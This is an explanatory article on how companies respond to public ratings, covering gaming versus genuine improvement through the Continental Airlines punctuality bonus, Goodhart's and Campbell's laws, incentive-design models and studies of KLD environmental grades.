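# How companies respond to being publicly rated: improvement and gaming

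## What a public rating measures and how a company can respond

A public rating is a published score, grade or rank that an outside body gives an organisation. Governments, newspapers, research groups and campaigners rate hospitals, factories, universities and airlines, and since 2023 they have also rated artificial intelligence developers. Ratings let buyers, investors and citizens learn things they could hardly find out alone, such as how often a hospital's patients die after an operation. They also give the rated organisations a reason to change their behaviour, though not always in the way readers hope.

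The US Department of Transportation has collected punctuality data from large airlines since 1987, and every month it ranks them by the share of their flights that arrive late. In 1994 Continental Airlines had the worst average rank of the ten airlines on the list. In February 1995 it promised each full-time employee $65 for every month it finished in the top five, and staff earned the bonus in ten of the first twelve months, as Forbes, Lederman and Tombe report in *Quality Disclosure and Gaming* (2011).

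Continental could have risen in the ranking even if its planes were still arriving late, though a passenger would probably assume they had started arriving on time. The department counts a flight as late only if it arrives 15 or more minutes behind schedule, so the rise could have come from planes arriving 14 minutes late instead of 15. Staff may have written down the wrong minute, or the timetable may have had more slack in it. Since a rank is relative, rivals may have got worse, or Continental may have had bad luck in 1994. The airline also scheduled more time on the ground between flights around then, and replaced or moved the senior manager at every airport.

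### Indicators and what they stand for

Underlying performance is what the rating is supposed to represent, such as quality of care, pollution or safety, whether or not anyone measures it. For the airline ranking, it is roughly how long passengers wait beyond the time they expected. An indicator is one observable item that the rater scores. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines the term technically as a set of statistics that serves as a proxy for something nobody can measure directly. A rating that shows several areas separately is a scorecard.

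*Quality Disclosure and Certification Theory and Practice* (2024), a review of research on published quality information, counts information as disclosure only if someone can verify it independently, which excludes most advertising. It also excludes word of mouth that nobody edits or scores, but places customer reviews on Amazon somewhere between word of mouth and disclosure.

Some indicators measure performance more directly than others. Input indicators cover what an organisation puts into its work, such as the share of a hospital's medical staff who are board certified. Process indicators cover how the organisation says it works, or can show it works, usually through policies and documents such as a written procedure for preventing infections. Outcome indicators cover results, such as the death rate after surgery.

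Outcomes are closest to what patients care about, but they are noisy and depend partly on things the hospital doesn't control, such as how ill its patients were on arrival. Documents are easy to check but also easy to produce. Even an outcome indicator can be a crude proxy. The department has the minutes of delay for every flight, but its ranking treats a flight that is 16 minutes late the same as one that is three hours late.

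### What a company can do about its score

Improvement is a change that raises underlying performance, with or without a rise in the score. An airline that cuts its three-hour delays to one hour has improved, although its place in the ranking stays where it was. Gaming is any action that raises the score without raising underlying performance. Four kinds of gaming recur across industries:

- Cosmetic compliance: the company adopts the policy or document that an indicator requires and leaves its practice unchanged. A hospital might write a hand-washing policy while its nurses wash their hands exactly as often as before.
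- Misreporting: the company gives the rater false or misleading data, as when a clerk enters 14 minutes for a plane that reached the gate after 15.
- Selection: the company raises its score by choosing easier cases. An employment office that wants a high placement rate can spend its time on the applicants who need help least.
- Boundary shifting: the company moves a harmful activity to a place, time, owner or product that the rating does not cover. The airline ranking covers only carriers with at least one per cent of domestic passenger revenue, so a large airline could hand its most delay-prone routes to a partner below that size.

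An airline can also improve its ranking by lengthening its scheduled flight times, because the ranking compares arrivals with the airline's own timetable. Forbes, Lederman and Wither (2019), in *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets*, studied three airlines that newly came under the reporting rule. These airlines lengthened their scheduled flight times by an average of 1.4 minutes, and their competitors on the same routes added about 2.3 minutes. Actual flight times did not change, but the on-time performance of the airlines that had already been reporting improved by 15 per cent.

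Whether this is gaming depends on how one defines underlying performance. Passengers gained nothing if they care only about the time from gate to gate, but a more accurate timetable is worth something to them if they also care about accuracy. If the rater has never said what the score stands for, no one can settle the question.

A company can also ignore the rating. Airlines without staff bonuses showed no sign of working to the 15-minute limit, though they appeared in the same public ranking as Continental. Neither did three airlines that introduced bonuses after 2000 (American, US Airways and United). They paid only for first place or, at two of them, second, in a list that had grown to between 17 and 20 airlines, and Hawaiian or Aloha came first in nearly every month. Forbes and her co-authors suspect that employees had little reason to work for a bonus they were so unlikely to get. The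 published version of the study, *Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices* (2015), stresses that firms differ in how they respond to the same ranking. There is less evidence outside aviation. Clementino and Perkins (2020), in *How do companies respond to environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings?*, observed that researchers knew comparatively little about companies' responses, and interviewed companies in Italy about theirs.

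Finally, a company can refuse to take part, at least when the rater needs its cooperation, for example to fill in a questionnaire. US airlines have little opportunity to refuse because the law requires them to report flights to and from 29 of the most congested airports. They all report their other flights voluntarily.

A single action can be both improvement and gaming. Continental planes that landed on course to be 15 to 16 minutes late reached the gate about 13 per cent faster than those on course to be less than ten minutes late, saving some 47 seconds on an average taxi of about six minutes. Planes running 25 minutes late or more sped up less, which is hard to explain unless staff had the 15-minute cut-off in mind. But passengers on the hurried planes did arrive sooner.

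Hurrying flights that are about to count as late improves an airline's score much more than it reduces delay. In those years about 21 flights in 100 were late and the average delay was about seven minutes, so 100 flights had about 700 minutes of delay in total. Suppose that staff get two flights in 14 minutes behind schedule instead of 15, so that they no longer count as late. The number of late flights drops from 21 to 19, a fall of almost a tenth, while total delay drops from 700 minutes to 698. The two minutes saved are improvement, and nearly all of the remaining change in the score is gaming. In simulations by Forbes and colleagues, this selective hurrying was enough to raise an airline at least one place in the ranking.

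### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two often-quoted laws describe what happens to an indicator when people start acting on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the first, which was about monetary policy, at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Britain had adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in several countries had targeted whichever measure of the money stock had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had targeted.

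Goodhart's law, in its original wording, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the regularity is real, not a spurious correlation, but depends heavily on the institutions in force when people collected the data. Once a central bank targets the measure, those conditions no longer hold, even if nobody cheats.

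In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted without a byline, Goodhart calls the sentence that became his law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He adds that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may be lenient about manipulation. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. It is stronger than Goodhart's original, which described only a tendency. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) think that later writers have stretched the law so far that its meaning may now be ambiguous. They also note that Campbell's law arguably came first.

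Donald Campbell was an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the social process it was meant to monitor. He called both claims pessimistic and described his evidence as mostly anecdotal.

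One of his examples was the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police department solves. Departments under pressure to raise it could distort it by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime. Under plea bargaining, a burglar could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. In that case the pressure damaged justice itself, which is a more serious harm than a misleading statistic.

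Based on Goodhart's law, we would expect Continental's on-time figure to be a less reliable guide to how long passengers wait than it used to be. Based on Campbell's law, we would also worry that ground crews attend to a plane that is 15 minutes late before one that is an hour late. Both could happen even if planes became more punctual overall.

### Scores that rise by chance

A score can also rise when the company has done nothing. Most scores contain some luck, and the companies at the bottom of a list are disproportionately those that had bad luck that year. Their luck is unlikely to be as bad again, so their next scores tend to be closer to the average. The same is true of companies with unusually good scores. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

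In a hypothetical group of twelve companies, underlying performance never changes. Based on performance alone, four would score 50, four 60 and four 70. Each year, luck adds ten points to half of each group and takes ten points from the other half. In the first year, two companies score 40, two score 50, four score 60, two score 70 and two score 80. A rater publishes the list and names the bottom four. In the second year, each company has an even chance of good or bad luck, regardless of its luck in the first.

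| Place in year 1 | Average score, year 1 | Average underlying performance | Expected average score, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom four | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| Middle four | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Top four | 75 | 65 | 65 |

On average, the bottom four can expect to gain ten points and the top four to lose ten. Naming the bottom four did not cause their gain, and complacency did not cause the top four's loss, though the rater might well conclude that both did. The bottom four remain below the overall average of 60 because they are somewhat worse than the others, though by less than their first scores suggested.

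### Telling improvement from gaming

Regression to the mean is one reason researchers compare rated organisations with similar unrated ones. If unrated companies that started at 45 gain 10 points and similar rated companies gain 14, the rating accounts for at most 4 points of the gain.

The same logic works inside a single company. Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, concluded that the bonus raised employee performance. They compared changes at airports where Continental's workers were eligible for the bonus with changes at airports where they weren't (working paper of the same title, 2000). Departure delays fell overall after the scheme began, so at least part of Continental's rise looks like improvement.

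Comparison groups are less reliable in competitive industries because rivals may react too. In Forbes, Lederman and Wither's timetable study, competitors lengthened their schedules by more than the newly rated airlines did, so a researcher who used those competitors as an unaffected baseline would have got the wrong answer. A comparison of scores also can't show whether the extra four points are improvement or gaming, so researchers need other data to tell.

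One source of evidence is an independent measurement of the same thing. Some aircraft recorded their arrival times automatically, while on others airline staff did it by hand. Nobody had a list of which Continental planes were which, so Forbes, Lederman and Tombe inferred it from rounding, because people who record times by hand tend to write down a delay of exactly zero. They classed a plane as manual if more than five per cent of its flights in any year had a reported delay of zero, which picked out 85 of Continental's 441 planes. The suspicious speed-up near 15 minutes was larger on the manual planes, as expected if some employees were taking a minute off the recorded time. It also appeared on the automatic planes, where that was harder to do. They concluded that Continental's staff had misreported some arrivals and had really hurried others.

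The remaining check is on outcomes that the rating leaves out. These should hold steady or get better if the company has improved, but some should get worse if it has only moved effort around. At Continental, other flights may have waited while ground crews dealt with a plane near the cut-off. The study compared pairs of Continental flights that landed at the same airport in the same minute, one of them at least 25 minutes late. The very late plane was almost 13 percentage points less likely to have the quicker taxi when its partner was near the cut-off than when its partner was less than ten minutes late. Yet it did not take longer than expected to reach its gate, so the partner had gone faster, apparently without delaying it. Further tests on flights landing within five minutes of a flight near the cut-off found no harm either, though the study could not rule out delays to flights it did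 not check.

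## Why effort follows the indicator

A ground crew that hurries one plane to its gate has less time for the others. Similarly, when an organisation has limited staff and several jobs to do, rewarding one job tends to draw effort from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this happens and how strong the reward should then be. They wrote about employers and workers, but their reasoning also applies to ratings if we replace the worker's bonus with what a good score brings a company, such as customers or cheaper loans.

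Their leading example was a dispute over whether American schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication. Outright misreporting was also a danger. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

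### The multitask model

A teacher divides her effort between basic skills (e₁) and higher-order thinking (e₂). Both benefit the school, and both take her time and energy. The school can't observe either effort directly. It sees a test score, which equals e₁ plus random noise, and has no measure of e₂. It pays her a fixed salary plus a bonus of α per point on the test.

The teacher raises e₁ until the α she would earn for one more unit no longer makes up for the extra effort. She puts in only as much e₂ as she would for its own sake, because none of her pay depends on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume this amount is more than zero, since people on a fixed wage usually do some work willingly.

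When the school raises the bonus, the teacher increases e₁. The effect on e₂ depends on how the tasks interact. If they compete for the same hours, more e₁ makes e₂ more of a burden, so she does less of it. If preparing a basic lesson makes a harder one easier to teach, e₂ also rises.

The school should allow for this when it sets the bonus. Leaving noise aside, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − k·B₂

where B₁ is the value to the school of one more unit of basic-skills teaching, B₂ is the value of one more unit of higher-order teaching, and k is how much of the second the teacher gives up for each extra unit of the first. Suppose B₁ is 3 and B₂ is 4. If the tasks don't compete, k is 0 and the bonus should be 3. If each extra unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of the other, it should be only 1. If it displaces a whole unit, the formula gives −1, so the school would want to penalise high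 test scores. A teacher can easily lower her pupils' scores on purpose, so a penalty would not work, and the best the school can do is to pay no bonus, even if the test is perfectly reliable.

The best bonus is even smaller when the score is noisy. Noise makes the teacher's pay depend partly on luck, and a teacher who dislikes risk will want compensation for that.

In the extreme case, where the worker finds an hour of one task exactly as tiring as an hour of the other, any bonus for the measured task, however small, draws all of her effort to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and the completion date is easy to check. The homeowner also wants courtesy and attention to detail, which nobody can measure. If the job is worthless without them, the best contract is a fixed payment,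 even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. This assumes the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee and divide it as the homeowner asks.

Besides offering bonuses, an employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another on a fixed wage. It can also forbid activities that compete for a worker's attention. Raters can do neither because they don't assign anyone's work, but a rated company could do both to keep effort from shifting away from its unmeasured work.

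The formal model assumes a bonus proportional to the score, noise that follows a bell curve, and a worker whose attitude to risk doesn't change with her income. A bigger difficulty in applying it to ratings is that a rater, unlike an employer, doesn't set the size of the reward. The rater chooses the indicators and their weights, but customers, investors and regulators decide what a higher score is worth. If the ideal reward for an indicator is zero, the rater's only option may be to drop it.

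### Ten safety staff

A hypothetical company has ten safety staff. Some of them inspect equipment and write reports, which a rater counts, and the rest repair the faults that the inspections find, which nobody outside the company sees. Let m be the number of staff on the measured task and u the number on the unmeasured one. True safety is √(m·u), so inspections are useless without repairs and repairs are useless without inspections. The company cares about safety and also about its score, and it chooses m and u to maximise

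√(m·u) + t·m

where t is the weight it gives to the score.

When t is 0, the company puts five people on each task and safety is √25, or 5. Any other split gives a lower value. With six and four, for example, safety is about 4.9.

Once the company is rated, t becomes 0.75, so each person it moves from repairs to inspections adds 0.75 to its total through the score. The first move lowers safety by only 0.1, the second by about 0.3 and the third by about 0.6, so all three are worth making. A fourth would lower safety by a full point, which is more than 0.75, so the company stops at three. Inspections, the measured task, now have eight people instead of five, repairs have two, and safety has fallen from 5 to √16, or 4.

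This is gaming, yet nobody lied to the rater, and all of the inspections were real.

The damage grows faster than the weight on the score:

| Weight on the score (t) | Measured staff (m) | Unmeasured staff (u) | Safety with 10 staff | Staff needed for safety of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | about 6 | about 4 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 12.5 |
| 1.33 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 16.7 |

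A company that cares a little about its score does almost no harm, because when staff are split almost evenly between the measured and unmeasured tasks, moving one person makes little difference. The harm becomes serious when the unmeasured task is already short of people.

So far the rating has changed only how the company divides its staff, but it may also lead the company to hire more. With t at 0.75, the company puts 80 per cent of its staff on inspections whatever the total, so with N staff, safety is √(0.8N × 0.2N), or 0.4N. Safety exceeds its old level of 5 only when N is above 12.5. With 12 staff, safety is 4.8 and the public is worse off than before the rating. With 15 it is 6, so the public is better off, though splitting the same 15 people evenly would have produced 7.5.

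An observer who sees only the amount of effort, or only how it is divided, will misjudge the rating. In the case with 15 staff, the number of inspectors rises from 5 to 12, which greatly overstates the gain in safety. But someone who noticed only that the share of staff on repairs had dropped from a half to a fifth would wrongly conclude that safety had got worse.

The result depends on safety requiring both tasks. If an extra inspector improved safety exactly as much as an extra repairer, moving people between the tasks would not change safety. The result also depends on the company caring about safety for its own sake. A company that cared only about its score would assign all ten people to inspections, which would reduce safety to zero.

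### Precise measures of the wrong thing

The rater in this example counts the inspectors accurately, and safety still falls. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, analysed contracts that reward something other than the employer's real objective. In general, these contracts fail to give the best incentives, even when the worker doesn't mind risk and so needs no protection from bad luck. How well they work depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

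*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties, risk and distortion. Risk is how much the measure moves for reasons outside the worker's control. Distortion is how far the actions that raise the measure differ from the actions that serve the objective. A count of inspection reports has hardly any risk but a lot of distortion. The number of serious accidents in a year has much less distortion, but at a small company it may go from zero to two and back by chance alone.

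Careful auditing of the count would deal with misreporting but not distortion. It could even do harm if customers and regulators gave the count more weight because it had been audited.

### Causes and correlates

In computer science, research on strategic classification studies how people change their observable features once they know how an algorithm uses them to make decisions. Much of this research has treated every such change as manipulation. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that this assumes a person's true quality stays the same when their observable features change. That is false for a student who raises her test score by studying.

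In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) separate gaming from improvement by asking whether the measured behavior causes the quality it is meant to indicate. They imagine a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants find out and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the applicants have improved. If good engineers simply tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise applicants' ratings without improving their skills. Historical data could look the same in both cases.

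Changing a cause of quality is improvement, while changing something merely correlated with quality is gaming. Miller and colleagues formalize this distinction by comparing average quality before and after people respond to the rule. They say the rule encourages improvement if average quality rises, and gaming if it doesn't.

The same problem arises with hospitals. Suppose patients survive more often at hospitals where more of the doctors are board certified. If certification teaches doctors something useful, a rating that rewards it will save lives. But if good hospitals just attract certified doctors, the rating may save none.

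Raters can use consequences of quality as indicators, not only causes. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a decision rule based solely on a consequence still produces improvement. It works when people find it easier to change a cause of quality and the consequence together than to change the consequence alone. Most outcome indicators are consequences in this sense. A low death rate, for example, is a consequence of good care, and a hospital may find that treating patients better is the easiest way to lower the rate. But hospitals can also choose their patients, so how far this holds for them is an empirical question.

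Good incentives are hard to design because, as Miller and colleagues prove in their main theorem, a procedure for designing them could also be used to discover causes. Such a procedure would take any set of data, together with how hard each change is for people, and either find a rule that produces improvement or correctly report that none exists. Suppose contributions and skill are linked, skill is the quality to improve, and people can change only their contributions. If the procedure finds a rule, contributions affect skill, and if it reports that none exists, skill affects contributions. Observational data alone can't in general show which way the influence runs, so no procedure can design good incentives from such data alone.

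The proof assumes that we already know which variables are linked, that causes never run in a circle, and that for every cause there is some change that would raise its effect. It also assumes that people respond to the rule in roughly the way that serves them best. Miller and colleagues claim that a designer who does no causal reasoning is unlikely to create good incentives. They don't claim that good incentives are impossible, since experiments can often establish causes.

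### When honest effort is the cheapest way to score

Even a rater that knows which actions count as improvement can't reward them directly, because it sees only the indicators. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the exact condition under which a scoring rule can still make someone choose those actions.

In their example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. A student can study, which helps with both, or cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test only, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework only. A student who wants to raise just one of the scores then gains more per hour by cheating or copying than by studying.

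To match one hour of studying, though, the student would have to cheat for 40 minutes and copy for another 40. Studying is the faster way to raise both scores together, so the teacher can make it the student's best choice by balancing the weights. If the test counts for half of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. In this version of the example, studying remains the best choice as long as the test's weight is between a third and two-thirds. If the test counts for 80 per cent, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points, so the student cheats.

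If dishonesty is too easy, no weighting of the test and homework will discourage both cheating and copying. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, the student could match an hour of studying with 48 minutes split between the two. The test would have to count for less than 40 per cent of the grade to discourage cheating, and the homework for less than 40 per cent to discourage copying, but together they must make up 100 per cent.

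Kleinberg and Raghavan consider rules that never lower a person's result for doing better on the indicators. They prove that no such rule will make a person choose the desired actions if that person can move effort out of them, score at least as well on every indicator and have effort to spare. If no such swap exists, some weighted sum of the indicators will work. A rater therefore can't improve incentives by using a more complicated formula.

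They suggest that a review site could apply this to restaurants. A restaurant can pay people to write good reviews or to check in at its premises, but better food raises both its reviews and its visitor numbers. A site that weighs both gives the restaurant more reason to cook well. Adding indicators helps when the same honest work raises several of them. In the ten-staff example, repairs raise no indicator, so no weighting could reward them. The rater would need a new indicator that repairs affect, such as the number of old faults an inspector finds still open.

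Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that each person has a fixed amount of effort and divides it in whatever way maximizes their score, and that the evaluator knows how much each action adds to each indicator. Real raters seldom know how easily a company could fake an indicator. Companies may not fully understand the rating either. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who know only part of the rule or part of how their actions affect the result.

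### Why higher stakes can make a score less informative

Gaming also affects the people who read the rating, because some companies are better at it than others. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) presents a model in which everyone has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can do more than that. An observer sees only the result and can't tell how much of it comes from each.

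Suppose a company's score is its natural score plus the stakes multiplied by its gaming ability. Company A has a natural score of 60 and a gaming ability of 5, and Company B has a natural score of 50 and a gaming ability of 20. With no stakes, they score 60 and 50. With stakes of 0.5 they score 62.5 and 60, and with stakes of 1 they score 65 and 70, so the worse company scores higher. As the stakes rise, the scores depend more on gaming ability and less on how good the companies are. If both companies had a gaming ability of 20, the gap between them would stay at ten points whatever the stakes, and readers could still compare them accurately.

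Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to more observers can make the information worse for those who were already watching. A public rating that informs investors reasonably well may therefore become less informative to them once customers and regulators start using it too.

The natural response to a score that can be manipulated is to give it less weight. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much less, using examples such as a bank that relies on credit scores. Before the bank uses the score, each extra point goes with one extra point of creditworthiness, so the bank starts with a weight of 1. Borrowers then game the score, and an extra point indicates a smaller difference in creditworthiness. The bank re-estimates and lowers the weight, and borrowers game less. The process might settle at a weight of 0.7, where re-estimating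 from the data produced under that weight gives 0.7 again.

The bank can do still better by going lower, perhaps to 0.6. At 0.7 it is already making the best use of the data it has, so a small cut barely worsens its use of that data. The same cut reduces gaming and makes every borrower's score more informative. The table shows this for a simple case in which gaming ability varies across borrowers, is unrelated to creditworthiness, and is strong enough to make the process settle at 0.7. In this case, the bank also corrects for the average amount of gaming.

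| Weight the bank gives the score | What each extra point then indicates | Average squared error (ignoring the score = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 87 |

Most of the benefit comes from abandoning the naive weight of 1, and going from 0.7 to 0.6 removes only about a tenth of the remaining error. But the bank will find it hard to stay at 0.6, because it can see that each point is then really worth 0.76. It will be tempted to raise the weight, and borrowers will respond by gaming more. A bank with many competitors can't keep the weight that low, because any bank that ignores part of the available information loses business to those that use it. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government could intervene. Readers of a public rating are in much the same position as competing banks, but the rater can commit on their behalf by giving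 less weight in the total to the indicators that companies can most easily manipulate.

The result holds for linear rules and responses, and only if people differ in gaming ability. Scores also remain fully informative in some models where better performers always find it easier to raise their scores, because they then stay ahead. For ratings, the most important assumption is that all the extra effort is gaming. Where companies respond partly by improving, as the company with ten safety staff did when it hired, a lower weight makes the score more accurate but weakens a reason to improve, so a rater may have to choose between informing its readers and motivating the companies.

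### Unpredictable weights

A rater could also leave companies unsure how much each measure will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a worker with two tasks who knows which is easier for him, while his employer does not. If he knows how the employer will reward each task, he concentrates on the easier one. If he is unsure which task will earn more, he has a reason to hedge by dividing his effort between them.

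Suppose a company has ten people, each of whom can add 3 points to indicator A or 2 points to indicator B. If the rater announces that each indicator counts for half the score, the company puts all ten on A and scores 15. Now suppose the rater will instead toss a coin after the work is done and count only one indicator. Putting all ten people on A now earns either 30 points or nothing, while putting four on A and six on B earns 12 points whichever is counted. A company that fears a very bad score may well prefer the 12, and the rater then gets work on both indicators.

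A company that cared only about its average score would still put everyone on A, because 30 or nothing averages 15. The method therefore works only if companies dislike risk, and it makes them bear more of it, which is why Ederer and colleagues don't find that opacity is always better. They identify some conditions under which opacity beats any transparent scheme and even removes the entire loss from the employer not knowing which task is easier. A large company with ratings in many countries might hardly mind one bad result, and so have little reason to hedge.

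Drawing new weights at random each year is different from keeping fixed weights secret. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that secrecy is generally a weak defence, because people can work out a hidden rule from the decisions it produces, and insiders who know it gain an advantage. Random weights leave no fixed rule to leak, but readers could no longer compare one year's total with the next unless the rater also published every indicator separately.

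## Which companies respond to a bad environmental grade

How hard a company works on its score depends on how much outsiders make the score worth to it. Much of the evidence comes from the environmental grades of KLD Research & Analytics, an American agency that began rating large public companies around 1990 for investors who wanted to own responsible ones. KLD's analysts read regulatory filings, company reports and the news, and talked to managers. They recorded a company's environmental "strengths", such as recycling or clean energy, and its "concerns", such as hazardous waste or substantial emissions.

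### How a grade reaches managers

A bad grade puts no pressure on a company unless somebody acts on it or managers fear that somebody will. Funds that avoid polluters may sell its shares. Investors who don't care about pollution may still read the grade as a warning of clean-up bills, outdated equipment or trouble with regulators. Customers may buy from a competitor, employees may prefer to work for one, and regulators can impose penalties.

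Managers also compare their company with its peers. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, describe several ways this could affect what a company does. It may not want to look worse than its rivals, it may copy the best-graded ones, or its managers may come to see lower pollution as normal in their industry. An ungraded company may clean up because it expects a grade soon.

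In the pollution studies, researchers observe the grade and the company's later emissions, and infer most of what happens in between. If companies respond more in industries with many competitors, for example, researchers take that as a sign that managers fear losing customers. They did not track whether customers or employees left. Researchers have measured investors' reactions more directly, though mostly in studies of other kinds of corporate responsibility.

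### Newly rated companies

In 2001 KLD extended its ratings to the whole Russell 1000, an index of the largest listed US companies, and in 2003 to the next 2,000 largest. It chose the new companies by size, not by environmental record, so researchers could compare them with unrated companies without worrying that the cleanest had volunteered to be rated.

Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used this expansion to study several hundred companies. They called a company poorly rated if KLD gave it at least one environmental concern and no strengths. They measured each company's response by its toxic emissions, which US plants must report to a government database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Companies that received a poor grade cut their emissions more than either unrated companies or newly rated companies with better grades did.

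Poorly rated companies responded more when they could improve cheaply. Chatterji and Toffel identified the companies that could do so by their high emissions relative to revenue, reasoning that a company that has done little still has easy cuts to make. Some cuts cost almost nothing. One electronics company reduced its lead emissions by replacing its solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18, and a chemicals company had its shift supervisors look for leaks every four hours. Poorly rated companies also responded more in highly regulated industries, such as mining, paper, chemicals and utilities, where they had more to gain from a better record.

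Sharkey and Bromley repeated the comparison using data on 252 companies from 2000 to 2004. Their estimates imply that, relative to unrated companies, emissions fell by 83 per cent at poorly rated companies and by 92 per cent at other rated companies. The difference between the two rated groups could be due to chance. Their data therefore support the claim that companies respond to being rated, but not that a bad grade prompts more improvement than a better one.

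The percentages can't be taken literally, because the study measured emissions on a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to companies that stop emitting altogether. If five companies each emit 10,000 pounds a year, and one stops emitting while the others change nothing, the average fall on this scale is about 84 per cent, although total pollution has dropped by only 20 per cent.

Regression to the mean could also explain part of Chatterji and Toffel's result. KLD counts high emissions as a concern, so a company is more likely to get a poor grade after an unusually dirty year, and its next year will probably be cleaner anyway. KLD chose companies by size, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison between rated and unrated companies, but it could affect the one between companies with poor and better grades. The finding about cheap improvement has the same weakness, because a company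 can have high emissions relative to revenue just because it had a bad year.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for the other results. There is no obvious reason why bad luck should fade faster in regulated industries. And if chance were the only cause, the emissions of companies with better grades should have risen after unusually clean years, but in Sharkey and Bromley's data they fell relative to those of unrated companies. The most convincing test would compare poorly rated companies with unrated ones that had been just as dirty. Sharkey and Bromley partly do this by adjusting for whether each company had been dirty for its industry the year before.

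Some organisations respond to a bad grade by attacking the rater. *Board reform versus profits*, a study of corporate governance ratings, cites business schools that tried to discredit *BusinessWeek*'s ranking after doing badly in it. Attacking the rater costs less than improving, and it may work if customers and investors already doubt the rating.

### Rated peers

Sharkey and Bromley's main question was whether a company pollutes less when KLD rates more of its peers. They defined peers as companies that describe their products in similar words in their annual reports. On average, each additional percentage point of rated peers went with emissions about 6.6 per cent lower. The whole of this average came from companies that had a rating themselves, and unrated companies showed no clear response. The pattern changed when the study separated industries by competition and regulation:

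| Emissions as more peers were rated | Less competitive industries | More competitive industries | Less regulated industries | More regulated industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly rated companies | No clear change | Lower | No clear change | Lower |
| Other rated companies | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Unrated companies | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Lower |

Poorly rated companies cleaned up alongside their peers only if they also faced strong competition or strict regulation. This suggests that a rating adds to other pressures and can't easily replace them. The unrated companies in regulated industries may have expected KLD to rate them next, or regulators to notice that they had fallen behind. Sharkey and Bromley compare this to a finding that fining a few companies for water pollution reduced it across a whole state.

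Regression to the mean can't easily explain these results, because a company's own bad year has no obvious connection to how many of its peers KLD rates. Shared technology is a more serious alternative explanation, since a cheaper filter would help a company and its peers at the same time. But the results held when the study adjusted for whether peers' emissions had fallen.

Timing is a harder problem. The share of rated peers rose largely because KLD widened its coverage in 2001 and 2003, so anything else that cut pollution in those years could look like a peer effect. Sharkey and Bromley couldn't adjust for each year separately because the years overlapped too closely with the ratings, so they assumed a steady trend instead.

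The results for poorly rated companies also rest on only about 70 of the study's 854 yearly observations. In competitive industries, the estimates imply that a ten-point rise in the share of rated peers would cut such a company's emissions by 98 per cent, which is hardly believable. They also imply that a poorly rated company in these industries with an average share of rated peers polluted more than an unrated one. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that such companies had chosen to focus on competing at the expense of the environment.

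Companies report their own emissions, so some of the fall could be misreporting. To test this, the study compared companies headquartered in states that inspected many facilities with companies in states that inspected few. Lying is riskier where inspections are common, so if companies were lying, the reported cuts should have been smaller there, but they weren't. The test is rough, though, because a company's plants may be in other states and the inspection figures date from 2009, five years after the emissions data end.

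### A good grade that lowered performance

KLD also rated companies on charity, calling them generous if they gave away at least 1.5 per cent of their pretax profits. Steven Lydenberg, one of its founders, hoped that companies without this label would give more to earn it. *Avoiding the Appearance of Virtue* (Lewis and Carlos, 2022) examined companies that KLD rated in the early 1990s. Those without the label did not respond, while those that received it cut their giving by about a quarter, from above 2 per cent of profits to about 1.5 per cent. The sample was 379 companies, according to BYU Marriott (2022), the business school where both researchers work.

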